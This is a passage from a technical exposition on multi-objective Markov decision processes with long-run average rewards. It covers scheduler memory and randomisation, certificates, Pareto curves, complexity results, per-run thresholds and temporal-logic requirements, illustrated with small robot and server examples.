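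With thresholds (0.6, 0.7), the first two rounds are the same, but no weighted average of the two vectors meets both thresholds. The third round uses weights (2/3, 1/3), which give both vectors the value 0.6 and the thresholds the value 0.633. The maximum over all schedulers is also 0.6, so no scheduler can meet both thresholds. The certificate in the table consists of these weights and the gain and bias of this round's single-reward problem.

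Each round that does not end the search adds a new vector, because its weighted value is at least z·v and every earlier vector has a lower one. If the single-reward solver always returns a memoryless deterministic scheduler, the search must end, since there are only finitely many of these. But there can be exponentially many, so this argument does not rule out a long search. By contrast, the full linear program can be solved in polynomial time.

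In practice the search over weights is usually faster. Its single-reward problems suit value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate for each state from the estimates of the possible next states. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which the search outperformed linear programming. MultiGain, which extends PRISM, uses linear programming for long-run averages.

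The 2025 paper also shows how to get certificates from the search when the goals are about reaching target states. When the answer is no, the search already produces the weights and values that prove it. If it is yes, the original algorithm establishes only that the thresholds lie below a weighted average of known vectors, so Baier and colleagues add a step that computes a suitable scheduler and its expected number of visits to each state-action pair.

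### The trade-off curve

A designer often has no fixed thresholds and wants to see which ones can be met. The optimal vectors form the Pareto curve (a surface if there are more than two rewards). For the robot, the curve is the segment from (0.4, 1) to (0.8, 0.2).

*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three corners. A robot has to travel 5 units in at most 5 time steps. In each step it can move 2 units with a 30% risk of breaking down, or 1 unit with a 5% risk. Breaking down on arrival still counts as reaching the goal. The two quantities to maximise are the probability of reaching the goal and the expected time left at the end.

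| Fast steps | Expected time left | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| only the last | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| the first and the last | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| all | 2.81 | 0.49 |

The robot can reach a point between two corners by choosing at random between their plans before it sets out. If it uses the first plan with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6, it has about 2.09 time steps left on average and reaches the goal with probability 0.74. Verscht and colleagues find each corner by maximising a weighted sum of these two values. Both are values at the end of a run, but they become long-run averages if the robot earns its final values again at every later step.

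In a finite model, the achievable set is a polyhedron, so each corner is the unique optimum for some choice of weights. This can fail in infinite models. Verscht and colleagues note that even in finite models, optimal points may not be achievable for some kinds of goal, including goals about long-run averages. With thresholds on expected lower limits, they are achievable in finite models because the set of achievable vectors is closed.

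Listing all the corners can take time exponential in the number of rewards. For example, suppose a robot starts in one of ten locked rooms, each with probability 1/10, and in each room chooses between two rewards that it can earn only there. There are 20 rewards and 2^10 = 1,024 ways to pick one reward per room. Each way gives a different corner, since the robot can earn more of one reward in a room only by earning less of the other. Checking a single threshold vector is still easy, because the linear program needs only 20 threshold inequalities.

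Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-values Markov decision processes*, study problems that end after a fixed number of steps. They show that the deterministic policies that no other policy improves on correspond to corners of a linear program's feasible set, and they list these policies by moving from one such corner to the next. They consider an exhaustive search feasible for problems of moderate size.

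Approximating the curve avoids having to find every corner. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01 in each average is acceptable. The first k − 1 thresholds then range over every combination of 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, and one linear program per combination maximises the last average. For every optimal vector, some computed vector falls short of it by at most 0.01 in each component. This takes 101 programs for two rewards, 10,201 for three and about 104 million for five.

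Choosing the points more cleverly reduces the number needed, but Brázdil and colleagues' general bound on the running time is still polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and exponential in the number of rewards. A designer can compute the whole curve for two or three rewards, but with ten it is more practical to test particular thresholds and use the margin and weights to decide which to relax.

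### Thresholds on the boundary

A solver that works with rounded numbers can give the wrong answer if the thresholds are close to the edge of the achievable set. The robot can meet (0.6, 0.6) but not (0.6000001, 0.6000001). A solver that tolerates errors of 10^−6 in each constraint may accept both. The exact margin for (0.6, 0.6) is zero, so a rounding error of 10^−9 could change the answer.

If the computed margin is well above the solver's error, rounding cannot have changed its sign. On the boundary, more digits of precision do not help, and only exact arithmetic can settle the question.

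Away from the boundary, a certificate can be rounded slightly and remain valid. For the thresholds (0.6, 0.7), the weights can be rounded to (0.67, 0.33) and g to 0.602 at start, 0.67 at site and 0.33 at base. All the inequalities still hold exactly, and the comparison at the start is 0.602 < 0.633, with only a small part of the gap lost to rounding.

Some rounding errors, however, do invalidate a certificate. The gain inequality forces g to be the same in every state of an end component. Where g is lowest, it must be at least its average over the possible next states, so g is equally low in all of those, and repeating the argument covers the whole component. If a solver returns 0.6666667 for one state in the component and 0.6666666 for another, the certificate is invalid, although the answer may well be right. Small errors in the reward inequality are easier to repair by adding a small constant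 to g in every state. This does not affect the gain inequality because both sides rise by the same amount.

The 2025 tool by Baier and colleagues avoids these repairs by storing all probabilities as fractions, solving the single-reward problems exactly and checking the finished certificates in exact arithmetic. It handles requirements in temporal logic, which describe how a run behaves over time, but not long-run averages. In tests on 165 combinations of a model and a requirement, producing certificates often took at most twice as long as giving the answer alone, but in a few cases it took much longer.

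Because the tool first divides the model into maximal end components, it must also certify that division. Within each component, it picks one state and gives every state two numbers, one that decreases along some path to the chosen state and one that increases along some path from it. Together these show that all the states can reach each other. To prove that no component could be larger, the tool ranks the components, treating each state outside them as a component of its own. Every action that can leave a component must be able to lead to one of lower rank. Several components therefore can't form a larger end component, because every action that leaves the lowest-ranked one can lead out of the group. For the robot, site and base have rank 1 and start has rank 2. A graph search finds all these numbers, and for about 88% of 167 benchmark models it added less than a quarter to the time the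 division took.

The remaining risk is a bug in the program that checks the certificate. In 2025, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Tim Quatmann and colleagues addressed this with a checker that they formally verified, meaning that a computer-checked proof shows it is correct. It handles expected rewards and the probability of reaching a target, one objective at a time. Verscht and colleagues instead verified all their theorems on multiple objectives in the proof language Lean, with the help of a large language model. Neither project covers certificates for several long-run averages. A checker for these would be simple to verify, since it would only need to add, multiply and compare fractions.

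## Schedulers without memory or without randomisation

A scheduler built from a solution of the linear program may need two modes and random choices, both of which engineers may want to avoid. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, note that small devices have little memory, that random choices make faults hard to reproduce, that medical users often dislike such choices, and that all copies of a product should have the same design. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, adds that simple controllers are easier to understand and cheaper to maintain, but warns that the usual measures of simplicity partly reflect how researchers choose to write schedulers down. For example, a memoryless scheduler for the drive with 165 states is still a table with 165 rows.

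### Where memoryless schedulers come close

The one-way example refuted Chatterjee's 2007 claim that memoryless schedulers can get arbitrarily close to every achievable vector. To find such a scheduler, the 2007 paper also proposed an NP algorithm, which guesses part of the answer and then checks it quickly. The linear program of Brázdil and colleagues avoids the guessing by allowing a second memory state.

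A memoryless scheduler can fail where a run can either stay forever or leave for good, because the scheduler either never leaves or is certain to leave eventually. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with only one reward. The expected average must be at least 3, and at least 55% of runs must average at least 1. To meet both requirements, the scheduler must stay forever in one particular end component with a probability between 0.1 and 2/3, which no memoryless scheduler can do.

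If every state can reach every other, a scheduler can always return to a state it has left, and the 2007 claim is true. Brázdil and colleagues prove this by slightly changing a solution of the linear program. Let x be any recurrent flow that satisfies the balance equations and the thresholds, and let u be the long-run frequencies of the scheduler that picks every action with equal probability. For a small δ, the mixture (1 − δ)x + δu still satisfies the balance equations and sums to 1. It is positive for every action, so the memoryless scheduler that picks each state's actions in proportion to it has a single recurrent class and produces these frequencies. If no reward is larger than M in absolute value, each average changes by at most 2δM.

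The same argument works for weakly communicating models if u uses every action in the single maximal end component. In these models, if some scheduler exceeds every threshold, a memoryless one can meet them all, so memory matters only at the boundary of the achievable set.

The robot with two rooms and an ordinary door shows what happens at the boundary. It starts in room A, earns 1 of the first reward for each step it stays in A and 1 of the second for each step it stays in B, and earns nothing when it crosses. If it crosses with probability ε at every step, it spends half its time in each room and earns

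((1 − ε)/2, (1 − ε)/2).

With ε = 0.01 this is (0.495, 0.495). The robot can earn (0.5, 0.5) only if the long-run share of time it spends crossing is zero. A memoryless scheduler can achieve this only by staying in one room forever, which earns (1, 0) or (0, 1).

With memory, the robot can toss a coin at the start, go to the chosen room and stay there. It can also earn (0.5, 0.5) without randomising by staying one step in A, two in B, three in A and so on, so that crossings take up a vanishing share of its time. This requires infinite memory. A robot that counts to 99 before each crossing earns (0.495, 0.495), the same as the memoryless robot with ε = 0.01.

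### The frequencies that memoryless schedulers produce

Let p and q be the shares of time that the robot spends staying in A and in B. It crosses equally often in both directions, so if c is the share for each direction, p + q + 2c = 1. The solutions of the balance equations form a triangle whose corners correspond to always staying in A, always staying in B, and crossing at every step.

Memoryless schedulers can produce every point of this triangle except those strictly between the first two corners. If c is positive, the robot can cross from A with probability c/(p + c) and from B with probability c/(q + c). If c is zero, it has to stay in one room, which gives one of the first two corners. The set of frequencies that memoryless schedulers can produce is therefore not convex.

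Yu and colleagues prove that the same is true of all weakly communicating models. The frequencies that memoryless schedulers can produce lie in the balance polytope, the set of all non-negative flows that satisfy the balance equations and sum to 1. Memoryless schedulers can produce every corner of this polytope and every point in its relative interior, which consists of the flows that are positive wherever some flow in the polytope is positive. Any flows they cannot produce therefore lie on the boundary.

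The proof for the relative interior is similar to the mixing argument. A flow that uses every action it can gives a memoryless scheduler with a single recurrent class. Each corner comes from a deterministic scheduler that moves to one recurrent class and stays there. Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis noted both facts in 2005 but gave no detailed proof.

Yu and colleagues also write that, for weakly communicating models, no equivalent linear program exists for maximising one average subject to a threshold on another. This is consistent with the equivalence proved earlier, because they consider only memoryless schedulers. The feasible set of a linear program is always convex, but the set of frequencies that memoryless schedulers produce is not, so no linear program can describe it exactly. Schedulers with memory can produce every point of the balance polytope, which makes the linear program exact.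 Yu and colleagues point this out, but prefer memoryless schedulers because they make their learning algorithm easier to analyse.

With one threshold, the program also gives the right optimal value for memoryless schedulers, although they may only be able to approach it.

### Strong duality and its limits

Yu and colleagues' main theorem is about replacing a threshold with a price. Suppose a scheduler should maximise the average of r while keeping the average of g at or above b. For a price λ ≥ 0, also called a Lagrange multiplier, let D(λ) be the highest value of

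(average of r) + λ · (average of g − b)

that memoryless schedulers can reach or approach. D(λ) is never lower than the constrained optimum, because the second term cannot be negative for a scheduler that meets the threshold. Strong duality means that the two are equal for the best choice of λ.

For example, suppose the two-room robot should stay in B as much as possible but spend at least half its time staying in A. For a given λ, always staying in A has value λ/2, and going to B and staying there has value 1 − λ/2. D(λ) is the larger of these, and its minimum is 1/2, at λ = 1. Memoryless schedulers can approach this value. If the robot crosses from A with probability 0.01 and from B with probability 0.0102, it stays in A half the time and in B about 49% of the time.

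The multiplier λ = 1 gives the right value but not a suitable scheduler. The two deterministic schedulers that each stay in one room are both optimal for this λ, but one never earns the reward for B and the other misses the threshold for A.

To prove the theorem, Yu and colleagues compare memoryless schedulers with the whole balance polytope. For a fixed λ, the rewards combine into a single reward, which is highest at a corner of the polytope. Memoryless schedulers can reach every corner, so D(λ) is the same for both sets.

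The constrained optimum is also the same. If some point in the relative interior exceeds the threshold, mixing a little of it into the optimal solution gives interior points that meet the threshold and are almost optimal. Otherwise, the flows that meet the threshold form a face of the polytope, and the optimum is at a corner of that face, which is also a corner of the polytope. The rest follows from linear programming duality.

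The theorem is stated for one threshold, and it can fail with two. Suppose the robot must also spend none of its long-run time crossing, so that p + q ≥ 1. The only memoryless schedulers that meet both thresholds stay in A forever and never earn the reward for B. But the best prices give a value of 1/2, and a robot with memory can earn this by tossing a coin at the start. The theorem extends to several thresholds if some scheduler exceeds all of them, because the relative interior then contains points that meet them.

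Yu and colleagues write that it is unclear whether strong duality over memoryless schedulers holds in multichain models. It fails in the one-way example, even with a single threshold that some memoryless scheduler exceeds. Suppose we maximise the second reward while keeping the first at least 1/2. Memoryless schedulers earn either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and only (1, 0) meets the threshold, so the constrained optimum is 0. But D(λ) is again the larger of λ/2 and 1 − λ/2, which is never below 1/2.

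### How many random choices are needed

In unichain models a memoryless scheduler is always enough, and it needs very few random choices. To see this, we introduce a non-negative variable for the amount by which each average exceeds its threshold, which turns the threshold into an equation. The program then has |S| balance equations, plus one equation for the total and k for the thresholds. One balance equation follows from the others, so at most |S| + k equations are independent.

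A corner of the feasible set has at most as many positive variables as there are independent equations. If every state has some flow, |S| of these variables give each state one action, leaving at most k extra actions in the whole model. States without flow don't change this bound, because their balance equations drop out too.

Maximising the first reward subject to the other k − 1 thresholds lowers the bound on extra actions by one more. If the original thresholds are achievable, the maximum average of the first reward is at least v_1, and an optimal corner has at most k − 1 extra actions. For a single reward, this gives the classical result that a deterministic scheduler is enough. The simplex method returns corners, but other methods may return solutions with many more random choices.

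To keep the simplified disk drive's average power within 1 watt and spend at most 6% of steps starting up, a memoryless scheduler must choose randomly between two actions in exactly one state. The scheduler has a choice only while the drive is on. Never switching it off breaks the power limit, with an average of 2 watts, and always switching it off at once breaks the start-up limit, with 1/12 of steps (about 8.3%) spent starting up. Switching it off with any fixed probability from 1/7 to 3/17 at each step meets both limits. If the model with 165 states is unichain, meeting two limits again requires a random choice between two actions in at most one state.

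### Choosing a deterministic scheduler at random

In multichain models, a scheduler may also need randomness to choose which part of the model to remain in. It can make all its random choices at the start by picking a deterministic scheduler at random and following it forever. By Kuhn's theorem, this is as general as choosing randomly at every step, but it may require infinitely many deterministic schedulers. Main and Randour (2025) point out in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* that imitating a scheduler that tosses a coin at every step requires uncountably many deterministic schedulers, because every infinite sequence of heads and tails must be possible.

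Main and Randour prove that if d payoffs have finite expected values under every scheduler, then choosing at random among at most d + 1 deterministic schedulers can achieve exactly the same expected payoffs as any given scheduler. This applies to long-run averages, discounted rewards and the probabilities of events. If some expected payoffs can be infinite but all are always well defined, such mixtures can still approximate every vector of expected payoffs that a scheduler achieves.

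The number d + 1 comes from Carathéodory's theorem. In two dimensions, the theorem is that every point of a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. For k thresholds on long-run averages, k schedulers are enough, because if a vector meets the thresholds, we can raise all its components equally until it reaches the boundary of the possible averages, where one fewer scheduler is needed. By Kallenberg's result on frequencies, these schedulers can all be memoryless. For instance, the robot that chooses between going and holding met the thresholds (0.6, 0.6) by tossing a coin between two such schedulers.

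Main and Randour illustrate the need for mixing with a commuter who can cycle or take a train that is often delayed by a strike. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units with probability above 90% and to take less than 27 time units on average. No deterministic plan achieves both goals, but the commuter can achieve them by choosing at random between always trying the train and trying it twice before cycling.

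The commuter has to remember which plan was chosen. In general, a mixture of k memoryless schedulers needs k memory values, while the two-mode scheduler always needs two. But the mixture makes no random choices after the start, so an engineer who knows which scheduler was running can reproduce a fault more easily.

### Deterministic memoryless schedulers

There are only finitely many schedulers that use neither memory nor randomness, but Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether any of them meets the thresholds is NP-complete, even with two objectives. The problem is in NP because a given scheduler is easy to check. They prove that it is NP-hard by a reduction from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

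Take the numbers 3, 5 and 9, which add up to 17. The run starts by moving to one of three states, with probabilities 3/17, 5/17 and 9/17. In each of these states, the scheduler chooses "yes" or "no", which leads to one of two end states where the run stays forever. The first reward is 1 for each step in the "yes" end state, and the second is 1 for each step in the "no" end state. For the target 8, the thresholds are 8/17 and 9/17. Since these add up to 1, the scheduler has to meet both exactly, which it can do by choosing "yes" for 3 and 5 and "no" for 9. For the target 10, no such scheduler exists, because no selection of the numbers adds up to 10.

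Delgrange and colleagues state the result for the probabilities of reaching the end states, which here equal the long-run averages. The problem is still hard if the two end states, which the run cannot leave, are changed to lead back to the start. The model is then unichain and every long-run average is a third of its previous value, but finding a deterministic memoryless scheduler still means solving the subset sum problem.

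If random choices are allowed, the scheduler can reach the target 10 by choosing "yes" for 3 and 5, and "yes" for 9 with probability 2/9, which gives 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. The problem is NP-complete without random choices, but linear programming solves it in polynomial time once a random choice is allowed in one state.

In multichain models, however, the problem can be hard for memoryless schedulers even if they can randomise. Suppose we replace each of the three choice states with a copy of the one-way example. In each copy, a memoryless scheduler earns only one of the two rewards, so each number again counts entirely towards one or the other. A second memory state makes this version easy too, because the scheduler can then toss a coin once in each copy.

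### Mixed-integer programs

Realistic models have too many deterministic memoryless schedulers to try each one. In experiments by Delgrange and colleagues, the number of such schedulers often exceeded 10^10,000. The researchers instead use a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving such programs is NP-complete in general, but solvers handle many large ones well.

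For long-run averages in a unichain model, one can add a variable b(s,a) for each action, equal to 1 if the scheduler chooses a in s and 0 otherwise. The extra constraints are

Σ_a b(s,a) = 1 and x(s,a) ≤ b(s,a).

The first constraint makes the scheduler choose exactly one action in each state, and the second allows flow only through that action. Delgrange and colleagues study rewards that add up until a run reaches a target, so one of their encodings limits y(s,a), the expected number of times the scheduler takes action a in state s. This number can be larger than 1, so the second constraint becomes y(s,a) ≤ V(s) · b(s,a), where V(s) is an upper bound calculated in advance.

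Their other encoding calculates a value for each state and objective, but these values can be wrong in end components. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move to a target. If it always stays, its probability of reaching the target is 0. But the usual equation then only sets this probability equal to itself, so a solver could set it to 1. Delgrange and colleagues add more yes-or-no variables to mark the states where a run is trapped and force the values of those states to zero.

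An implementation in Storm, with Gurobi as the solver, computed trade-off curves for 13 benchmarks, including models with tens of thousands of states. It solves a series of mixed-integer programs, each of which shows that another region of vectors is either achievable or not. Searching over weights would not be enough, because the achievable set is no longer convex and some optimal vectors may not maximise any weighted sum. The curve can be very large, since in the worst case every deterministic memoryless scheduler contributes a point. Objectives that can be infinite may need such large constants that rounding errors make the results unreliable.

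The same method can find deterministic schedulers with a fixed amount of memory by searching for a memoryless scheduler in an enlarged model, where each state combines an original state with a memory value. Even a little memory can help. In one of Delgrange and colleagues' examples, the scheduler should reach each of two targets with as high a probability as possible. The best deterministic memoryless schedulers achieve the probabilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). A deterministic scheduler that acts differently on its first visit to one state achieves (1, 0.8).

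## Requirements on each run, temporal logic and steady-state limits

A scheduler can meet thresholds in expectation even if none of its runs meets them. In the one-way example, the scheduler that tosses a coin at the start meets (0.5, 0.5) on average, but each run earns only one of the two rewards.

Whether this matters depends on whose needs the thresholds describe. Brázdil and colleagues give the example of a file server where each user has a 20% chance of a 2,000 kB/s connection and an 80% chance of a 20 kB/s one. The average of 416 kB/s reasonably measures the server's overall performance, but no user gets that speed. A single user cares more about the probability of a fast connection, say at least 1,500 kB/s.

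### Thresholds on each run

The requirement can therefore apply to the probability that a run meets all the thresholds. There should be a scheduler σ with

P_σ[ lim inf_{T→∞} (1/T) · ( r_i(s_1,a_1) + ... + r_i(s_T,a_T) ) ≥ v_i for every i ] ≥ ν.

Brázdil and colleagues call this the satisfaction objective, and the one with expected averages the expectation objective.

The robot that chooses between going and holding shows how much meeting thresholds in expectation can differ from meeting them on individual runs. If a run at site is careful in a fraction c of its steps, it earns an output of 1 − 0.5c and a safety of c. Both are at least 0.6 if c is between 0.6 and 0.8. So a robot that always goes, and is then careful in 60% of its steps at site, meets the thresholds (0.6, 0.6) with probability 0.8. But its expected output is only 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.56, which is below the threshold. The scheduler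 that meets (0.6, 0.6) in expectation does not meet both thresholds on any run.

In a model where every state can reach every other, if some scheduler meets the thresholds in expectation, then under another scheduler a run meets them with probability 1. The converse holds even if a run meets them only with positive probability. To see why, take a typical run that meets them and count how often it uses each action in its first T steps. By the law of large numbers, any limit of these frequencies as T grows satisfies the balance equations, so a single run gives a solution of the smaller linear program, the one without transient flow.

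For general models, this leads to an algorithm with three steps:

1. For each maximal end component, solve the smaller program inside it. The component is good if the program has a solution.
2. Compute the highest probability with which a scheduler can reach the good components.
3. Answer yes if this probability is at least ν.

Reaching a set of states is a single-reward problem, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time. In the one-way example, neither end component is good for (0.5, 0.5), so the answer is no for every positive ν.

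As the thresholds rise, the highest possible ν falls in jumps, because it changes only when a component stops being good. For the robot, it is 1 while the output threshold is at most 0 and the safety threshold is at most 1, because both site and base are then good. If the output threshold is slightly positive, base is no longer good and the highest possible ν drops to 0.8. It stays at 0.8 until the thresholds are too high for site as well, and then drops to 0.

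The trade-off curve for ν and the two thresholds therefore consists of two separate pieces, the point (1, 0, 1) and the segment from (0.8, 0.5, 1) to (0.8, 1, 0). Brázdil and colleagues point out that the curve may not contain its end points. For example, if being careful earned no output, the segment would end at (0.8, 0, 1), but that point would not be optimal because the robot can meet the thresholds (0, 1) with probability 1.

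### Ever-longer phases

The robot with two rooms and an ordinary door needs infinite memory to earn (0.5, 0.5) on every run, because it must keep changing rooms while the fraction of time it spends crossing tends to zero.

If the thresholds may be missed by a small ε, a memoryless randomised scheduler can achieve the same probability ν in any model. Outside the good components, it maximises the probability of reaching them. Inside a good component, it uses every action at least occasionally, so all its runs there have the same long-run averages. For example, the two-room robot that crosses with probability 0.01 at each step earns (0.495, 0.495) on every run. Unlike in the one-way example, the scheduler does not need memory, because it never needs to leave a good component.

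To meet the thresholds exactly, Brázdil and colleagues run a sequence of these memoryless schedulers σ_1, σ_2, ..., each closer to the desired frequencies x than the one before. Each needs a warm-up before its averages become reliable. Let κ_i be a number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − 2^−i, the frequency of every action under σ_i never again falls more than 2^−i below its target. The scheduler follows σ_i for n_i steps, where n_i is so large that

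- the phase lasts at least as long as its own warm-up, n_i ≥ κ_i;
- all earlier phases together last at most 2^−i · n_i steps, so that they hardly affect the average at the end of the phase;
- the next warm-up is also short in comparison, κ_{i+1} ≤ 2^−i · n_i.

Without the last condition, a bad start to each new phase could repeatedly pull the average down, and these dips would reduce the lower limit.

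The probabilities that the individual phases go wrong add up to at most 1, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many phases go wrong, with probability 1. The lower limit of each action's frequency is therefore at least its target. Since the targets add up to 1, no frequency can exceed its target in the long run, so the frequencies converge to x.

The memory is only a step counter, but the phases can be very long. If the two-room robot crosses with probability 2^−i in phase i, it changes rooms about once in a thousand steps in the tenth phase, and the warm-up for that phase takes more than a billion steps. In this model it is much simpler to make each stay one step longer than the last, but the phases work in every model.

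The crossing probability must not fall too fast. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a similar scheduler as crossing with probability 1/2^k in the k-th step, which is correct only if "step" means a whole phase. If the probability halved at every step, the expected number of crossings would be at most 1, and the robot would eventually stay in one room forever.

### One program for both kinds of threshold

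An investor may want the highest expected return, provided that the long-run return is non-negative with probability at least 95%. Chatterjee and colleagues give this example of a problem that mixes the two objectives. The three-step algorithm cannot solve the problem because it treats each end component separately and ignores expected values, so they use one linear program for the whole problem.

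Suppose that reward i has an expected threshold v_i and also a per-run threshold u_i, which a run should meet with probability at least p_i. Each run may meet some of the per-run thresholds and miss others. When the scheduler settles, it commits to a set N of thresholds that the rest of the run will meet. The program has a separate recurrent flow x_N(s,a) for every possible set N, and w_N(s) is the probability that a run settles in s with commitment N. The constraints are

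- for every state s, the transient equation from Brázdil and colleagues' program, with Σ_N w_N(s) in place of w(s);
- for every N, the balance equations for x_N and, in every maximal end component C, the same total for w_N as for x_N;
- for every i, the expected threshold: Σ_N Σ_{s,a} r_i(s,a) · x_N(s,a) ≥ v_i;
- for every C, every N and every i in N, the commitment: Σ_{(s,a) in C} r_i(s,a) · x_N(s,a) ≥ u_i · Σ_{(s,a) in C} x_N(s,a);
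- for every i, the probability: Σ_{N containing i} Σ_{s,a} x_N(s,a) ≥ p_i.

The sum of x_N over C is the probability that a run settles in C with commitment N. Dividing the commitment inequality by this sum shows that the average reward of these runs must be at least u_i. The inequality is linear in the undivided form given above.

The commitment must hold in each end component separately, because a run that stays in one component cannot make up for a low average with rewards from another. Within a component, a single inequality is enough even if the flow consists of disconnected parts, as in the two-room example, because the scheduler can switch between the parts in ever-longer phases so that every run follows all of them in the right proportions.

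In one of Chatterjee and colleagues' examples, a run can settle in a state that earns (4, 0) per step or in a component like the two rooms, where it earns up to 1 per step of either reward. The expected averages must be at least 1.1 and 0.5. At least 80% of runs must also average at least 0.5 of the first reward, and at least 80% must average at least 0.5 of the second. At least 60% of runs must therefore do both, because 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. These runs divide their time equally between the two rooms. Another 20% settle in the (4, 0) state, and the last 20% stay in the second room. The expected averages are 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 4 = 1.1 and 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.5, so every requirement holds exactly. Every scheduler that meets the requirements must produce all three kinds of run.

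The program can also maximise a probability. Suppose the robot with site and base must meet (0.6, 0.6) in expectation, and we want as many runs as possible to meet both thresholds themselves. Only two flows are needed, one for runs that commit to both thresholds and one for all other runs. The expected thresholds fix the total flow of careful steps at 0.4, and a committed run must be careful in at least 60% of its steps, so at most 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 of runs can commit. This is possible:

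| Share of runs | Behaviour | Output | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | at site, careful in 60% of steps | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2/15 | at site, always fast | 1 | 0 |
| 1/5 | at base | 0 | 1 |

This scheduler needs a little more memory than the earlier one for the same expected thresholds, because when it reaches site, it must choose between the two behaviours there, with probabilities 5/6 and 1/6, and remember its choice.

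### Which combinations are expensive

With k per-run thresholds there are 2^k possible commitments, so the size of the program can double with each new threshold. For the drive with 165 states and three commands in each, ten separate per-run thresholds mean 1,024 recurrent flows with 495 variables each, about half a million in all. How many flows are needed depends on what the designer asks for, as Chatterjee and colleagues work out:

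| Requirement, in addition to expected thresholds | Recurrent flows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every run meets all per-run thresholds (with probability 1) | 1 | polynomial |
| At least a share ν of runs meets all of them together | 2 | polynomial |
| Each threshold i has its own probability p_i | 2^k | exponential in k |
| Both of the last two at once | 2^(k+1) | exponential in k |

All four are polynomial in the size of the model if k is fixed. Related thresholds can also reduce the number of flows. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a download service where 95% of premium connections must average at least 5 Mbps and 80% at least 8 Mbps. A connection that reaches 8 Mbps also reaches 5 Mbps, so only three of the four commitments are useful.

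The last combination in the table is NP-hard, even without expected thresholds, so a polynomial algorithm is unlikely. The proof turns a logical formula with m variables into a cycle of m states. In each state, the scheduler sets one variable to true or false, so it sets every variable again in each round of the cycle. For every variable, at least half of the runs must always choose true, and at least half must always choose false. No run can do both, so each run must keep one value for each variable. A joint requirement is that at least half of the runs make every clause of the formula true in the long run, which is possible only if some assignment satisfies the formula. Conversely, if such an assignment exists, the scheduler can meet all the requirements by having half of the runs follow it and the other half follow its opposite.

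Without the joint requirement, this proof does not work. Chatterjee and colleagues leave open whether separate probabilities alone can be handled in polynomial time.

### Temporal logic and automata

Some requirements concern the order of events, which a sum of rewards cannot express directly. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In an example from Etessami and colleagues, a server has two clients, and every request from a client should eventually receive a response. Serving one client more reliably may make service to the other less reliable, so the designer sets a minimum probability of meeting the requirement for each client.

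The states of the MDP may not record whether a request is still waiting, but a two-state automaton can. A request moves it to "waiting", and a response returns it to "nothing waiting". Every request is answered if and only if the automaton is in "nothing waiting" infinitely often.

In the product of the MDP and the automaton, each state is a pair (s,q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. The scheduler has the same actions with the same probabilities as in the MDP, and q changes according to the automaton's transitions. With one automaton for each client, the product has four copies of every MDP state. The question about histories becomes a question about which product states a run visits infinitely often, which the product's end components determine.

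Etessami and colleagues handle several formulas by adding end states to the product. For each set R of formulas, they find the product states from which some scheduler satisfies all of R with probability 1, and they give each of these states an action that leads to a new end state for R. The probability of satisfying a formula is then the probability of reaching an end state whose set contains it.

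The linear program for reaching end states needs only transient flow. For each formula i, the total flow into its end states must be at least the formula's required probability. In one example, a single choice among three actions leads to two targets with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) or (0.5, 0.5). A flow of 1/2 on the first action and 1/2 on the third meets the requirement (0.55, 0.25).

A memoryless scheduler is enough to reach the end states of the product. In the original model, it becomes a finite-memory scheduler because it must track the automaton's state.

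For fixed formulas, the procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of a formula. This is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a single formula, but formulas are usually short and models large. The 2025 certificates of Baier, Chau and colleagues are for queries of this kind.

### Combining formulas with long-run averages

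Rewards carry over to the product because they depend only on the MDP state and the action. Suppose the formula requires visiting certain states infinitely often, as in the server example, and call a maximal end component of the product accepting if it contains such a state. A run that stays in an accepting component can satisfy the formula without changing its long-run averages, because ever-longer phases can visit every state of the component infinitely often while making the extra visits increasingly rare. To ensure that the formula holds with probability at least p, it is therefore enough to add one inequality to the program, requiring the total recurrent flow in accepting components to be at least p.

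The scheduler again needs infinite memory. Suppose the two-room robot earns 1 for each step it stays in B but must return to A infinitely often. Its average can be exactly 1 if the returns become ever rarer. If it instead returns once every 100 steps and spends two of them crossing, it averages 0.98.

Forejt and colleagues add an operator to the temporal logic that is true on a run if, in the long run, a condition holds in at least a given fraction of the run's steps. In their example, a server told at startup to act as a load balancer must satisfy this condition in at least 99% of steps: if a request arrives, the server forwards it in the next step and later receives a confirmation. The whole specification must hold with probability at least 0.95.

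The 99% refers to steps, and the condition counts as true in every step without a request. If requests arrive in fewer than 1% of steps, the server could ignore all of them and still meet the requirement. To require that the server handles 99% of requests, a designer can use a reward of 0.01 for each request handled and −0.99 for each one missed, with a threshold of 0. The automaton then has to record whether the server handled a request.

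As usual, the method translates the formula into an automaton, forms the product and analyses its end components. If a formula allows some states to be visited only finitely often, the method removes these states before it looks for end components. It puts them back to compute the probability of reaching a winning component, since a run may still pass through them on the way. The method takes doubly exponential time and covers formulas in which "until" does not occur inside "always" or inside the new frequency operator.

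### Limits on the time spent in given states

A designer may also want to limit how much of its time a system spends in certain states. This is known as steady-state planning or steady-state policy synthesis. For a set B of states, a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the requirement is

L ≤ Σ_{s in B} Σ_a x(s,a) ≤ U.

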